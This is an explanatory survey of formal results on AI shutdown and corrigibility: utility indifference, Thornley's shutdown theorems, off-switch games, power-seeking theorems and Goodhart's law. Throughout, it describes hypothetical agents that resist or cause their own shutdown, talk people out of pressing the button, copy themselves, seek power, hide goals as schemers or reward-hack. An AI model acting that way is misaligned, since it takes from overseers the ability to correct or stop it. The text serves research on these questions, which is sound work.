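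Utility indifference, a technique due to Stuart Armstrong, restores the balance after every action. If somebody presses the button after the agent has taken action a, the agent receives U_S plus a correction:

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

Here E is the expected value. The second term cancels the value the agent expects from U_S, and the first replaces it with the value the agent would expect if nobody pressed the button. The agent's expected total is then the same whether or not somebody presses the button, so it will not give up anything to make a press more or less likely. It also shuts down when somebody presses the button, because the correction does not depend on what it does afterwards.

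Soares and colleagues proved that this design fails the fourth requirement. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery, and leaving out the stop command would save time worth one point. Under U_S, machinery that won't stop is a loss of 1,000 points. But the correction then rises by 1,001, which cancels the loss and adds the point saved, so the agent leaves the command out.

The design also gives the agent a reason to press its own button. Suppose the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5 points. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. An unpressed button then always means heads, so the expected score given no press is 10. The correction gives the agent an average of 10 after a press too, so it builds the arm.

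These are failures of one design. Soares and colleagues thought it possible that no simple combination of U_N and U_S would work, but they did not prove it, and they called the problem "wide-open". In 2019, *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* presented agents meant to satisfy all five requirements. The requirements as stated are also too imprecise for a no-go theorem. For example, it is unclear how much effort an agent should spend on keeping its creations obedient while "otherwise" pursuing its goal.

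### Thornley's conditions

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved three theorems that also cover many agents that do not maximise expected utility. In the first theorem's setting, the agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Its choice affects only the probability that somebody will press the button. The agent believes this probability is g if it leaves the button alone, a lower value f if it tries to prevent a press, and a higher value h if it tries to cause one.

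A trajectory is a full sequence of states and actions, and a lottery assigns probabilities to trajectories. P is the lottery the agent expects after a press, and U is the lottery it expects without one. In the table, X ≽ Y means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y, X ≻ Y means that it prefers X to Y, and X ~ Y means that it is indifferent between them.

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
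|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Other available options do not affect how the agent compares two lotteries | If X ≽ Y in one set of options, then X ≽ Y in every set |
| Backward Induction | The agent predicts its next choice and evaluates its present actions accordingly | Prevent gives fP + (1 − f)U, Leave gives gP + (1 − g)U, Cause gives hP + (1 − h)U |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | The agent does not care in itself whether it interfered with the button | t ~ t′ if trajectories t and t′ differ only in the choice of Prevent, Leave or Cause |
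| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between equally good lotteries makes no difference | If X ~ Y and p + q = p′ + q′, then pX + qY + rZ ~ p′X + q′Y + rZ |
| Transitivity | Preferences are consistent across three lotteries | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z |
| Better Chances | The agent wants a higher probability of whatever it prefers | For p > q, X ≻ Y exactly when pX + (1 − p)Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Y |

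The First Theorem is that an agent meeting all six conditions always chooses Prevent if U ≻ P and Cause if P ≻ U. Suppose the probability of a press is 10 per cent under Prevent, 50 per cent under Leave and 90 per cent under Cause. An agent that would rather keep running has a 90 per cent chance of doing so under Prevent, compared with 50 per cent under Leave and 10 per cent under Cause. By Better Chances it prefers the 90 per cent chance, and since it doesn't mind having interfered, it chooses Prevent.

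This conclusion is unsurprising, because an agent that can make a preferred outcome more likely without giving anything up will do so. The theorem is useful mainly because it states the premises exactly. An agent that never tries to influence its button in such a setting must either violate one of these premises or have no preference between U and P.

### Complete preferences and patience

The Second Theorem shows that agents with complete preferences rarely lack such a preference. An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two lotteries, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent with incomplete preferences has preferential gaps, pairs of lotteries where it neither prefers one nor is indifferent. Someone choosing between two very different careers may have such a gap, because a slightly higher salary in one would not settle the choice, as it would if they were indifferent.

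If an agent's preferences satisfy Completeness, Option Set Independence and Transitivity, it is indifferent between any two options when it prefers neither, and anything it prefers to one it also prefers to the other. Thornley gives the example of an agent that discovers facts. It may have a short run or a long one, can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. The agent can be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run, so in at least 30 of the 36 pairs it prefers either the earlier or the later shutdown, and the First Theorem applies.

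The Third Theorem deals with the objection that interfering with a button takes time and energy. It assumes that the agent gets a utility at each time step, and that it is indifferent between trajectories with the same utilities and the same shutdown time, a condition called Pareto Indifference. It keeps Option Set Independence, Completeness and Transitivity. Let a, b and c be any sequences of utilities. An agent is patient in a given case if it would give up e units now for ke units later, and would not accept e extra units now at the cost of le units later:

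- ⟨a, i − e, b, j + ke, c⟩ ≻ ⟨a, i, b, j, c⟩
- ⟨a, i, b, j, c⟩ ≻ ⟨a, i + e, b, j − le, c⟩

The theorem is that in every such case at least one of these also holds:

- ⟨a, i − e, b, j + ke, c⟩ ≻ ⟨a, i, b, shutdown⟩, so the agent would give up e units to avoid shutdown
- ⟨a, i, b, shutdown⟩ ≻ ⟨a, i + e, b, j − le, c⟩, so it would give up e units to bring shutdown about

Suppose the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts at step 2 than 50 at step 1, whatever comes later. Then it prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩. If it is indifferent between shutting down at once and first spending a step discovering nothing, it is also indifferent between ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ and ⟨50, shutdown⟩. By transitivity, it prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩, so it would give up 50 facts at step 1 to delay shutdown by one step. A more patient agent that preferred 101 facts at step 2 to 100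 at step 1 would give up 100.

Developers could train impatient agents, which would have less reason to resist shutdown, but an agent that ignores later rewards is of little use for long tasks. Thornley notes that impatience could still help if people could ensure that interfering with the shutdown button always required the agent to give up more than it was willing to.

Thornley also considers whether a useful agent could violate the other conditions. An agent that violated Backward Induction would not think even one step ahead, and one that violated Better Chances could hardly act sensibly under uncertainty. Utility indifference violates Option Set Independence, but it has the faults described above. Training an agent to dislike interfering with its shutdown button seems more natural. But an agent that has learned not to block the button might still talk people out of pressing it, build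 a decoy or copy itself elsewhere. Thornley argues that nobody yet understands trained systems well enough to tell whether such a dislike is general and strong enough. This judgement concerns present methods and is not part of any theorem.

Suppose a company proposes an agent that maximises the number of facts it expects to discover, with a fixed bonus worth three facts for shutting down, and claims that the agent will never try to influence its shutdown button. We can reject this claim from the description alone, because the agent satisfies all of Thornley's conditions for the First Theorem. When it expects to find five more facts, it will prevent the button from being pressed if it can do so without giving up any facts. When it expects to find only one, it will cause the button to be pressed. A different fixed bonus would not help, because the number of facts the agent expects to find varies.

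The theorems do not show whether large language models meet their conditions. Researchers test directly how such models respond to shutdown, for instance with *ShutdownMod* (2026), which turns any trajectory into a shutdown evaluation.

### Agents that do not compare short runs with long ones

Thornley's own proposal gives up completeness. He wants to train agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A POST fact-finder prefers five facts to four when both runs are short or both are long, but has no preference between any short run and any long one. This lack of preference cannot be indifference, because if the agent were indifferent between a long run and each of the two short runs, transitivity would make it indifferent between four facts and five in a short run. It must therefore have preferential gaps, so the Second and Third Theorems do not apply to it.

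A lack of preference between options does not determine which one an agent will choose, so POST needs further conditions. In a 2025 paper, Thornley proved that POST and some of these conditions together yield an agent that maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each trajectory length is. Such an agent has no reason to use resources to change when it shuts down.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested in 2026 whether training can produce this behaviour, in experiments described by Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Their agents move around a small grid, collect coins and can press a button that makes the game longer. The training reward, called DReST, pays an agent less for choosing the same length repeatedly. Cullen and colleagues measured two things:

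- Neutrality is −Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l), summed over the possible lengths l. With two lengths it is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, about 0.47 if it chooses one of them 90 per cent of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one.
- Usefulness is the number of coins the agent collects as a share of the most it could collect in a game of that length, averaged over the lengths it chooses.

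The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures. This shows that training can produce the pattern in small grids, where an agent can only move around. But a system that plans in the real world has many more ways to influence its own shutdown.

Thorstad objects that these agents sacrifice a lot of performance for safety. Suppose the short game allows one coin and the long game allows 100. An ordinary agent always extends the game and collects 100 coins. A neutral agent extends it half the time and averages 50.5, yet it gets a perfect usefulness score because each run is scored only against others of the same length. The number of coins lost has no upper limit, but with two lengths, a neutral agent that plays each game as well as possible still collects at least half as many as the ordinary agent. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in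 the everyday sense.

In this example the ordinary agent does better by postponing the end of its trajectory, which is what POST is supposed to prevent. The loss is a stronger objection when staying on is harmless. For example, a delivery robot should recharge before its battery runs out, but a POST agent might have no preference for doing so if a flat battery counts as the end of a trajectory.

Incomplete preferences may also be unstable. A POST agent has no preference between a short run of five facts and a long run of four, or between that long run and a short run of four. It could therefore swap the first run for the long one, then the long one for the last, losing a fact and gaining nothing. Decision theorists call this a money pump. The agent could avoid it by never accepting an option worse than one it has already given up. But an agent that can rewrite itself might instead fill in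 its missing preferences, and the Second and Third Theorems would then apply to it. The agents in the grids could not modify themselves, so the experiments provide no evidence on whether this would happen.

### When the off switch carries information

The First Theorem assumes that the agent learns nothing from somebody wanting to switch it off, which Thorstad considers unrealistic. His dog would rather eat something disgusting from the street than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI system could take a shutdown request as a sign that carrying on would be harmful. If it also cares about respecting people's wishes, it will not be indifferent to having ignored the request, so it violates one of the six conditions. Developers would still have to find out whether a trained system cares enough.

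In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already formalized the value of this information. Their robot is designed to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once and bypass the off switch, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and letting the human decide. Suppose the action is worth +2 or −1 to the human with equal probability, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once yields (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 on average. A human who always knows which case it is will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so deferring yields (2 + 0)/2 = 1 on average. The robot therefore defers instead of bypassing the switch.

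This robot's preferences are complete, but the First Theorem does not apply, because bypassing the switch changes more than the probability that the human presses it. If the robot defers and the human does not switch it off, the action must be good and is worth 2. If the robot bypasses the switch, the action also goes ahead when it is bad, so it is worth only 0.5 on average.

The result depends on how reliable the human is. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability p, the good action goes ahead with probability 1 − p and the bad one with probability p. Deferring then yields ½ × 2(1 − p) − ½ × p = 1 − 1.5p. This is more than 0.5 only if p is below 1/3.

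A more confident robot tolerates less error. If it believes that the action is good with probability q, it gains by deferring instead of acting only if p is below (1 − q)/(1 + q). This limit is about 5 per cent at q = 0.9 and about half a per cent at q = 0.99. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also notes that a very uncertain robot asks so often that it is of little use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a version where the robot learns from what the human communicates. The robot never disables the switch if the human is fully rational, but with a less rational human it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

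An agent's uncertainty also has to be of the right kind for it to accept shutdown. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that maximises people's inner satisfaction and is unsure only whether opiates or stimulants produce more of it. It would learn from people's reactions to the drugs, but it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop the drugging. A robot in the off-switch game also needs an estimate of how often the human errs, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that it cannot get one from the human's behaviour alone.

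Even a perfectly rational human may not be enough if the robot has information that the human lacks. Suppose a robot wants to install a software update. The robot knows whether anyone has tested the update, and the human knows whether there is a backup. There is a 50% chance that the update has been tested and, independently, a 50% chance that there is a backup. A tested update is worth 2. An untested one is worth 1 if there is a backup and −5 if there isn't.

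If the robot always waits for approval, a human with no backup expects (2 − 5)/2 = −1.5 and refuses, while one with a backup expects (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 and agrees. The average result is 0.75. If the robot instead installs tested updates immediately and waits for approval only on untested ones, the human knows from the waiting that the update is untested, and agrees only if there is a backup. The average is then ½ × 2 + ¼ × 1 = 1.25. The second policy is better for the human, even though the robot bypasses the human half the time.

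*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) proves that the best policy can have an AI system bypass its off switch even when it has exactly the human's goals. In the example, a message that the update had passed its tests would make waiting just as good as acting. In some games, however, the paper finds that a limited amount of communication makes the best policy defer less. The proof refutes the claim that a shared goal and a rational human guarantee deference, but it does not show that bypassing the switch is harmful, since in these games the AI system does so only when that is best for both.

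Developers could also drop the requirement that an agent must not cause its own shutdown. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson defend this approach in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024). An agent that wants to be shut down will press its shutdown button if it gains access to it, so a dangerous new ability may lead to a shutdown instead of an accident. The main worry is that an agent without access might manipulate people into pressing the button, although Goldstein and Robinson consider this less serious than Soares and colleagues did.

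### An agent rewarded for asking permission

A more direct method is to reward the agent for deferring, whatever it believes about the human. Nayebi (2025) presents such a design in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, after a no-go result for simpler ones. That result concerns environments where the agent can replace all its later rewards with a constant more than twice any genuine reward. Some states that people consider catastrophic also earn a positive reward, while shutting down earns zero. Nayebi concludes that no single reward function can meet all five of the 2015 requirements across these environments. The result therefore assumes both a badly chosen reward and a way to tamper with it.

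In his own design, the agent maximises a weighted sum of five scores. The weights below satisfy his conditions if task performance ranges from −1 to 1.

| Score | Range | Example weight | Largest difference it can make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for approval before acting | −1 to 1 | 20 | 40 |
| Keeps the off switch working | −1 to 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Tells the truth | −1 to 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Avoids irreversible effects | −1 to 0 | 3 | 3 |
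| Performs its task | −1 to 1 | 1 | 2 |

An agent that waits for approval scores 40 points more on the first line than one that acts without it. The other four lines can change the total by at most 19 points, so waiting is always better. Nayebi proves that, for a single decision, every optimal policy waits, keeps the switch working, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects, and only then considers the task. The design avoids the no-go result because it rewards waiting and because the model contains no action that changes how the scores are calculated. Having five scores is not the reason, since their weighted sum is a single reward.

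The agent waits even if the human is irrational, which is an advantage over the off-switch game. But a careless human may still approve something harmful. To show that the human benefits on average, Nayebi uses a theorem from Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt's *Human Control* (2023). The theorem requires that the human always stops an action that is worse than shutdown in expectation, and that shutting down at the start does no harm on average. An agent that asks before every step also takes up a lot of its supervisor's time.

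In practice, developers would have to train a system to estimate the five scores. Nayebi proves that the probability of a violation in a single decision is at most Cε, where ε combines the errors in the scores and in the agent's planning, and C depends on the weights. With the weights above, C is about 1.4, so if ε is 0.01, the probability of a violation is at most about 1.4 per cent. But the bound depends on the largest error in any possible situation, including those that never came up in training, and a finite set of tests cannot establish how large that error is. The bound also does not cover an agent whose scores an attacker has overwritten. Nayebi uses the halting argument to show that no general check exists for that case, although checks over a limited number of steps remain possible.

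The proof for many decisions in a row requires much stronger conditions. One part guarantees a net benefit to the human only if the expected task score in every safe situation is at least B. Since B is also the highest possible task score, every safe step would have to be perfect, and even then the formula allows no error.

The other difficulty is that the proof covers only very impatient agents. Patience depends on the discount factor γ, which is the value of a reward one step later relative to an immediate one. The proof assumes that each of three safety margins, calculated from the weights, exceeds 2Bγ′, where γ′ is γ/(1 − γ) and B is here replaced by the largest possible total score. With the weights in the table, that total is 34 and the smallest margin is 1, so γ must be below 1/69. Other weights allow a somewhat higher value. But the smallest margin is always less than the fourth weight,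 and Nayebi's conditions make the largest total more than 4.5 times that weight, so γ must be below 0.1 whatever the weights are. Nayebi suggests widening the gaps between the weights for more patient agents, but that would also raise the largest total. With γ below 0.1, a reward two steps away counts for less than a hundredth of an immediate one, so the agent would rarely act for the sake of a later result.

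## Theorems on power-seeking

Thornley's First Theorem covers an agent that already prefers running to shutting down, or the reverse. It doesn't determine which an agent with an unknown goal would prefer. Many researchers expect most agents to prefer running, because an agent that has shut down can do nothing more for its goal. Money, computing power and freedom of movement seem just as widely useful. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that a few such means help with most final goals (things an agent wants for their own sake), so agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same means.

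Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with many different goals would tend to seek resources and power, and Nick Bostrom gave the best-known statement of the idea in 2012. Marvin Minsky had earlier imagined a machine that turns the whole planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. Sceptics such as Yann LeCun think such stories project human drives onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019) that in many simplified environments, the tendency to seek power follows from the environment's structure and requires no human-like drive.

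### How the theorem defines power and "most"

The theorem applies to Markov decision processes, simplified worlds with a finite number of states. The agent always knows which state it is in, and the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. Rewards depend on the state, and an optimal policy maximizes total reward, with later rewards discounted by γ as before.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by how well an optimal agent would do from a given state on average:

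POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\*(s, γ) is the highest total reward the agent can expect from state s under the reward function R, and E is the average over some distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot control the state it is already in. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step.

Suppose an agent can either shut itself down permanently or go to a hub, from which it can commit permanently to making paperclips, growing wheat or building houses. Let the reward for each state be a random number between 0 and 1. The shutdown state then has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. At the hub the agent can choose the best of three draws, which averages 3/4, so the agent seeks POWER by going there.

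Suppose the agent doesn't discount, so it cares only about its long-run average reward. The hub's own reward then doesn't matter, and the best policy is to reach the end state with the highest reward. If the four end states' rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution, ties have probability zero and each end state has a 1/4 chance of being the best. Three of the four are behind the hub, so going there is optimal for 3/4 of reward functions. This equals the hub's POWER only because the rewards are uniform. Under another distribution the POWER would change, but the share would still be 3/4. With 999 end states behind the hub, the share would be 99.9 per cent. An agent that cared only about the next step would compare shutdown with the hub itself, and would go to the hub for half of reward functions.

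The published theorem uses orbits instead of random draws. The orbit of a reward function is the set of reward functions made by rearranging the same numbers among the states. If the end states have rewards of 10, 5, 2 and 0, there are 24 arrangements. The 10 is at shutdown in six of them and at a state behind the hub in the other 18. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour the hub, they mean that in every orbit at least as many arrangements favour the hub as favour shutdown.

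The proof relies on a symmetry in the environment. Swapping the rewards for shutdown and paperclips turns any arrangement that gives shutdown the 10 into one that gives paperclips the 10. Different arrangements remain different after the swap, so at least as many arrangements favour the hub as favour shutdown. The swap works because the hub leads to a state that, like shutdown, the agent never leaves.

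The theorem implies that, under most reward functions, an agent that doesn't discount future rewards does better by avoiding any particular final state when it can reach at least two others. In the video game Pac-Man, "game over" is one final state among thousands, so the agent does better by escaping the ghosts under most reward functions, although few of them have anything to do with the game's score.

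Even within the model, seeking POWER does not always tend to be optimal. In one small environment that Turner and colleagues built, the action leading to higher POWER (3/4 compared with 2/3) is optimal for only a third of reward functions. They also caution that real tasks are often only partly observable and that trained policies are rarely optimal, so their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

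### When training chooses the rewards

The figure of 3/4 depends on treating the four end states alike, and it changes if something about the agent's origin favours one of them.

| How the end states get their rewards | Share of agents that go to the hub |
|---|---|
| All four are random numbers between 0 and 1 | 3/4 |
| Shutdown is between 0 and 2, the others between 0 and 1 | 3/8 |
| Training always gives shutdown the highest reward | 0 |
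| Training always gives houses the highest reward | 1 |

In the second row, shutdown's reward exceeds 1 with probability 1/2, and then shutdown is certain to be best. Otherwise, it is best with probability 1/4. Shutdown is therefore best with probability 5/8.

The theorem remains true in every row. If a developer deliberately gives shutdown a reward of 10, 18 of the 24 rearrangements of that reward function still favour the hub, but the developer did not pick a rearrangement at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "most" gives every arrangement in an orbit equal weight, although people may be more likely to specify some than others. They add that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that it may be hard anyway to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. That may well be true, but the theorem does not support this claim about the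 difficulty of design.

Training can also make power-seeking more common than a symmetric draw would. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy write in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want only as a means. For example, if people reward a trading system for keeping cash in reserve because cash is useful, the system might learn to value cash for its own sake.

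### From optimal agents to retargetable ones

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the agent need not be optimal. They instead require its decision procedure to be retargetable, which roughly means that changing the procedure's settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Let θ stand for the settings, such as the value assigned to each outcome, and let p(X | θ) be the probability that the procedure picks an outcome from the set X. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if the same rearrangement of the settings turns every θ with p(A | θ) > p(B | θ) into one with p(B | θ) > p(A | θ).

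If n different rearrangements do this and never produce the same settings twice, then in every orbit at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. For the hub, n is 3, because one can swap shutdown's reward with that of paperclips, wheat or houses. This gives the ratio of 18 to 6. The earlier theorem guaranteed only that shutdown would not have the majority.

Many procedures meet the condition. An agent that always picks the worst outcome is retargetable, since swapping two rewards redirects it too. So is a simple learner that tries every action enough times and then sticks with the one that gave the most reward. A procedure that shuts down regardless of its settings isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

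Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the effect of training with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple. Suppose the agent's reward depends on which items it holds at the end. The first room contains a key, but the agent has to leave the room to find a sword. If an algorithm that can explore several rooms trains an agent to stay in the first, the key must earn a higher reward than the sword, so swapping the two rewards will make the agent leave. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room under any such reward, so nobody can retarget it this way. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable algorithms will generally be more retargetable, because people value algorithms they can direct towards many tasks.

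The result also depends on which settings one rearranges. The player in *Montezuma's Revenge* has five possible first actions, including climbing down a ladder. If the other four are fatal and the settings assign values to actions, four fifths of the arrangements favour an action that kills the player. If the settings instead assign values to the situations the player can end up in, most arrangements favour climbing down and staying alive. Turner and Tadepalli point this out, and consider retargetability over outcomes both more useful and more worrying. An argument for power-seeking therefore needs a reason to think that the system chooses actions by their outcomes, and that training sets the values it assigns to those outcomes.

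Turner and Tadepalli offer such a reason, which they label speculation. They suggest that a highly trained agent may pursue goals represented inside it, and that different reward settings would train different goals into it. Even if both suggestions are right, Turner and Tadepalli's conclusion applies to most reward settings, and developers use only a few. In an online discussion, Elstner and another participant agreed that the theorems describe what happens when somebody selects from a collection of possible agents, which is weaker than showing that a particular trained agent will probably seek power.

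The same discussion mentions work by Victoria Krakovna that comes closer to trained agents. In 2023 she and Janos Kramar considered all the goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training. They assumed that the agent learns one of these goals at random, and proved that under some simplifying conditions it will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. In the example with the hub, suppose that none of the four end states occurred in training. The training rewards then leave their values open, and if those values are drawn at random and symmetrically, the figure is again 3/4. This is a better model of training than a random reward function, but it still assumes symmetry wherever training leaves something open, whereas a system trained to stop on request in a thousand situations might well stop in the next one too.

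### Wanting power and wanting it enough

Philosophers have questioned whether even a correct theorem would support the fears behind it. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad argues that the leading theorems face several challenges as formal support for the claim that artificial agents are likely to seek power. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that Bostrom's statement conflates the claim that power would make most goals more likely to be achieved with the claim that agents will actually pursue power. The first claim doesn't imply the second, because an agent has many goals and may be unwilling to sacrifice the rest for one of them. Someone who wants to be rich may still refuse to rob a bank, even an unguarded one. Thorstad adds that an argument for catastrophe has to show that AI agents would be willing to disempower humanity completely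 to gain power.

A defender can answer that the theorem can still cover an agent with many goals, because a single reward function may already combine them all. This is correct, but the dispute then becomes how much weight the combined goal gives to people. A randomly arranged reward function gives them no special weight, whereas developers try to make a trained system give them a great deal. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the related point that a nation-state may seek power without trying to obliterate every competitor, because it may also care at least modestly about people elsewhere.

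Arguments for convergence also rest on a more basic assumption, an account of what it is for a means to "promote" a goal. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that none of the existing accounts it considers supports dangerous convergence.

### Weaker results from decision theory

*Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow 2024) examines what instrumental rationality alone would lead an agent to do if its desires were random. Gallow found that such an agent is biased towards leaving less to chance, preserving its present desires and keeping more choices open for later. He found no bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

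The bias against chance can be quite small. Suppose an agent can choose outcome A, outcome B, or a coin toss between C and D, and the value of each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1. The coin toss is worth the average of two values, which is less often extreme than a single value. It is the best option with probability 7/24, or about 29 per cent, instead of the 33 per cent expected without bias.

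One reply to Gallow is that the biases he did find are the ones that matter most for shutdown, since a system biased towards preserving its desires and keeping its options open has two reasons to resist being switched off or retrained. Another is that real goals are seldom as unstructured as random ones. For example, more resources nearly always help with making as many paperclips as possible. But this second reply is no longer a claim about most goals, and depends instead on what sort of goals developers are likely to instil.

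The bias towards preserving desires is also in dispute. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so does not fail to take the means to any goal it has. A commenter discussing the paper online replied that developers may well build systems that judge the future by their present values, roughly as people do. Such a system would count a change of goals as a loss before it happened. The reply is plausible, though it again depends on how developers build the system.

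Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the thesis but doubts that it predicts much, because one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. For instance, running a shipping company and running a chemistry laboratory each allow an agent to do things that the other doesn't, and which gives it more power depends on what it wants to do.

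Tarsney considers the thesis more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. If one option allows an agent to do everything another allows and more, the agent can do at least as well by taking it, whatever its goal, so the argument doesn't require counting goals. In practice, the option would also have to require little sacrifice and be likely to succeed. An agent that could gain control only by risking a war might do better to leave things as they are.

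### Turner's own reservations

In May 2023 Turner added a warning to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his informal account of the first paper. He still thought the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He mainly objected that it gives a very unrealistic picture of what reward functions do. The agent in the theorem maximises the reward function, whereas in training, rewards determine how the learning algorithm adjusts a network's parameters, and the resulting system may not pursue reward at all. Turner thought his paper with Tadepalli treated reward functions more realistically.

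His 2024 essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* criticised arguments that infer what training will produce from the number of possible systems of each kind. Several readers disagreed. One replied that engineers design reinforcement learning algorithms to maximise reward, even if nobody can prove that they succeed, and that it would be strange to expect the imperfections of real training to fix a system that would be misaligned after perfect training. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats those imperfections as a safeguard. But it assumes the system would be misaligned after perfect training, and a theorem about most reward functions can't show that a particular developer's reward function is one of the bad ones.

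Another reader asked about systems trained for a very long time to achieve results in varied environments. Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea: "You train for agency, you might well get agency". He was mainly criticizing the claim that a language model with light additional training would become a schemer, a system that hides its real goals from its developers. As another commenter noted, developers have since gone beyond such training by using reinforcement learning on models' step-by-step reasoning. Turner's criticism is therefore less reassuring about current systems than it was about those of early 2024, but the case for concern about current systems rests on their training and behavior.

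### Counting goals and counting molecules

Physicists also argue from what most possibilities have in common when they derive the second law from statistical mechanics. They give equal weight to every microscopic state with the same energy.

The equal weighting is an assumption, but physicists have tested its consequences. In 1912 Otto Sackur and Hugo Tetrode used it to calculate the entropy of a gas by counting microscopic states, and their result agreed well with measurements on mercury vapour. An inventor also cannot get round the assumption by choosing the velocities of 10²² molecules individually. AI developers, however, choose their training rewards, and nobody has measured how often training produces each possible goal.

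Some evidence from neural networks counts against equal weighting. In 2022 Ethan Caballero and colleagues trained a network to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems, with 19,999 possible answers, and one of their training sets contained 992 problems. If every table of answers that gets those 992 right were equally likely, the network would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of solving any new problem. But it learned to solve new problems, even though the vast majority of those tables are wrong, because training strongly favours some tables over others.

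Some defenders of counting arguments reply that we should count a network's parameter settings instead of the functions it could compute. Many more settings may produce a simple rule like addition than produce a particular arbitrary set of answers, so this count could better predict what training produces. To use it against an alignment proposal, researchers would have to know what share of the settings that fit the training data leads to power-seeking, and they don't yet understand the space of settings well enough to work that out.

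The theorems do refute one common argument for safety, which is that a capable planner will let people switch it off whatever its goal is, because nobody has given it a survival instinct. The argument fails for any planner that chooses by outcomes and can prevent the shutdown. In the example with the hub, the planner avoids shutdown for three quarters of the arrangements of its rewards, even without a survival instinct.

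Now suppose the developer proposes the same planner but explains how training will make shutdown its highest-ranked outcome, as in the shutdown-seeking agents that Goldstein and Robinson defend. It is no objection to this proposal that most other reward functions favour the hub, just as it is no objection to a particular sentence that most strings of letters are meaningless. A critic would have to show that the training will fail to produce the intended ranking, or that the ranking is itself harmful. Thornley's First Theorem is more useful for showing harm, because it starts from the agent's actual preference. An agent that meets his conditions and prefers being shut down will try to get its own button pressed.

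## Theorems and measurements on optimising a proxy

Developers can seldom measure exactly what they want from a system, so they train it to optimise a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for their goal. A video site, for example, may train its recommender on watch time because it cannot measure whether people are glad they watched. Reward hacking is scoring well on the proxy while failing at the intended task. In one racing game, an AI-controlled boat spun in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track.

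Goodhart's law is the adage "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces it to a 1975 remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart, which Keith Hoskin reworded in 1996 and Marilyn Strathern made popular a year later. Of all the candidate no-go results in alignment, it is the closest in form to a physical law, because researchers have both proved versions of it and measured curves that show it. The adage leaves open how soon a measure fails and whether further optimisation then does harm or merely stops helping, and the theorems give different answers depending on their premises.

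### A proxy that leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied proxies that omit part of what people care about. In their main example, the designer of a recommender wants to maximise the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and quality, which are easier to measure.

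Suppose the site starts with a lot of diversity and well-being, and the system then shifts resources towards the proxy.

| Stage | Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Designer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first, because the site had neglected revenue and quality. Further optimisation leaves the designer worse off than at the start, even though the proxy rises throughout.

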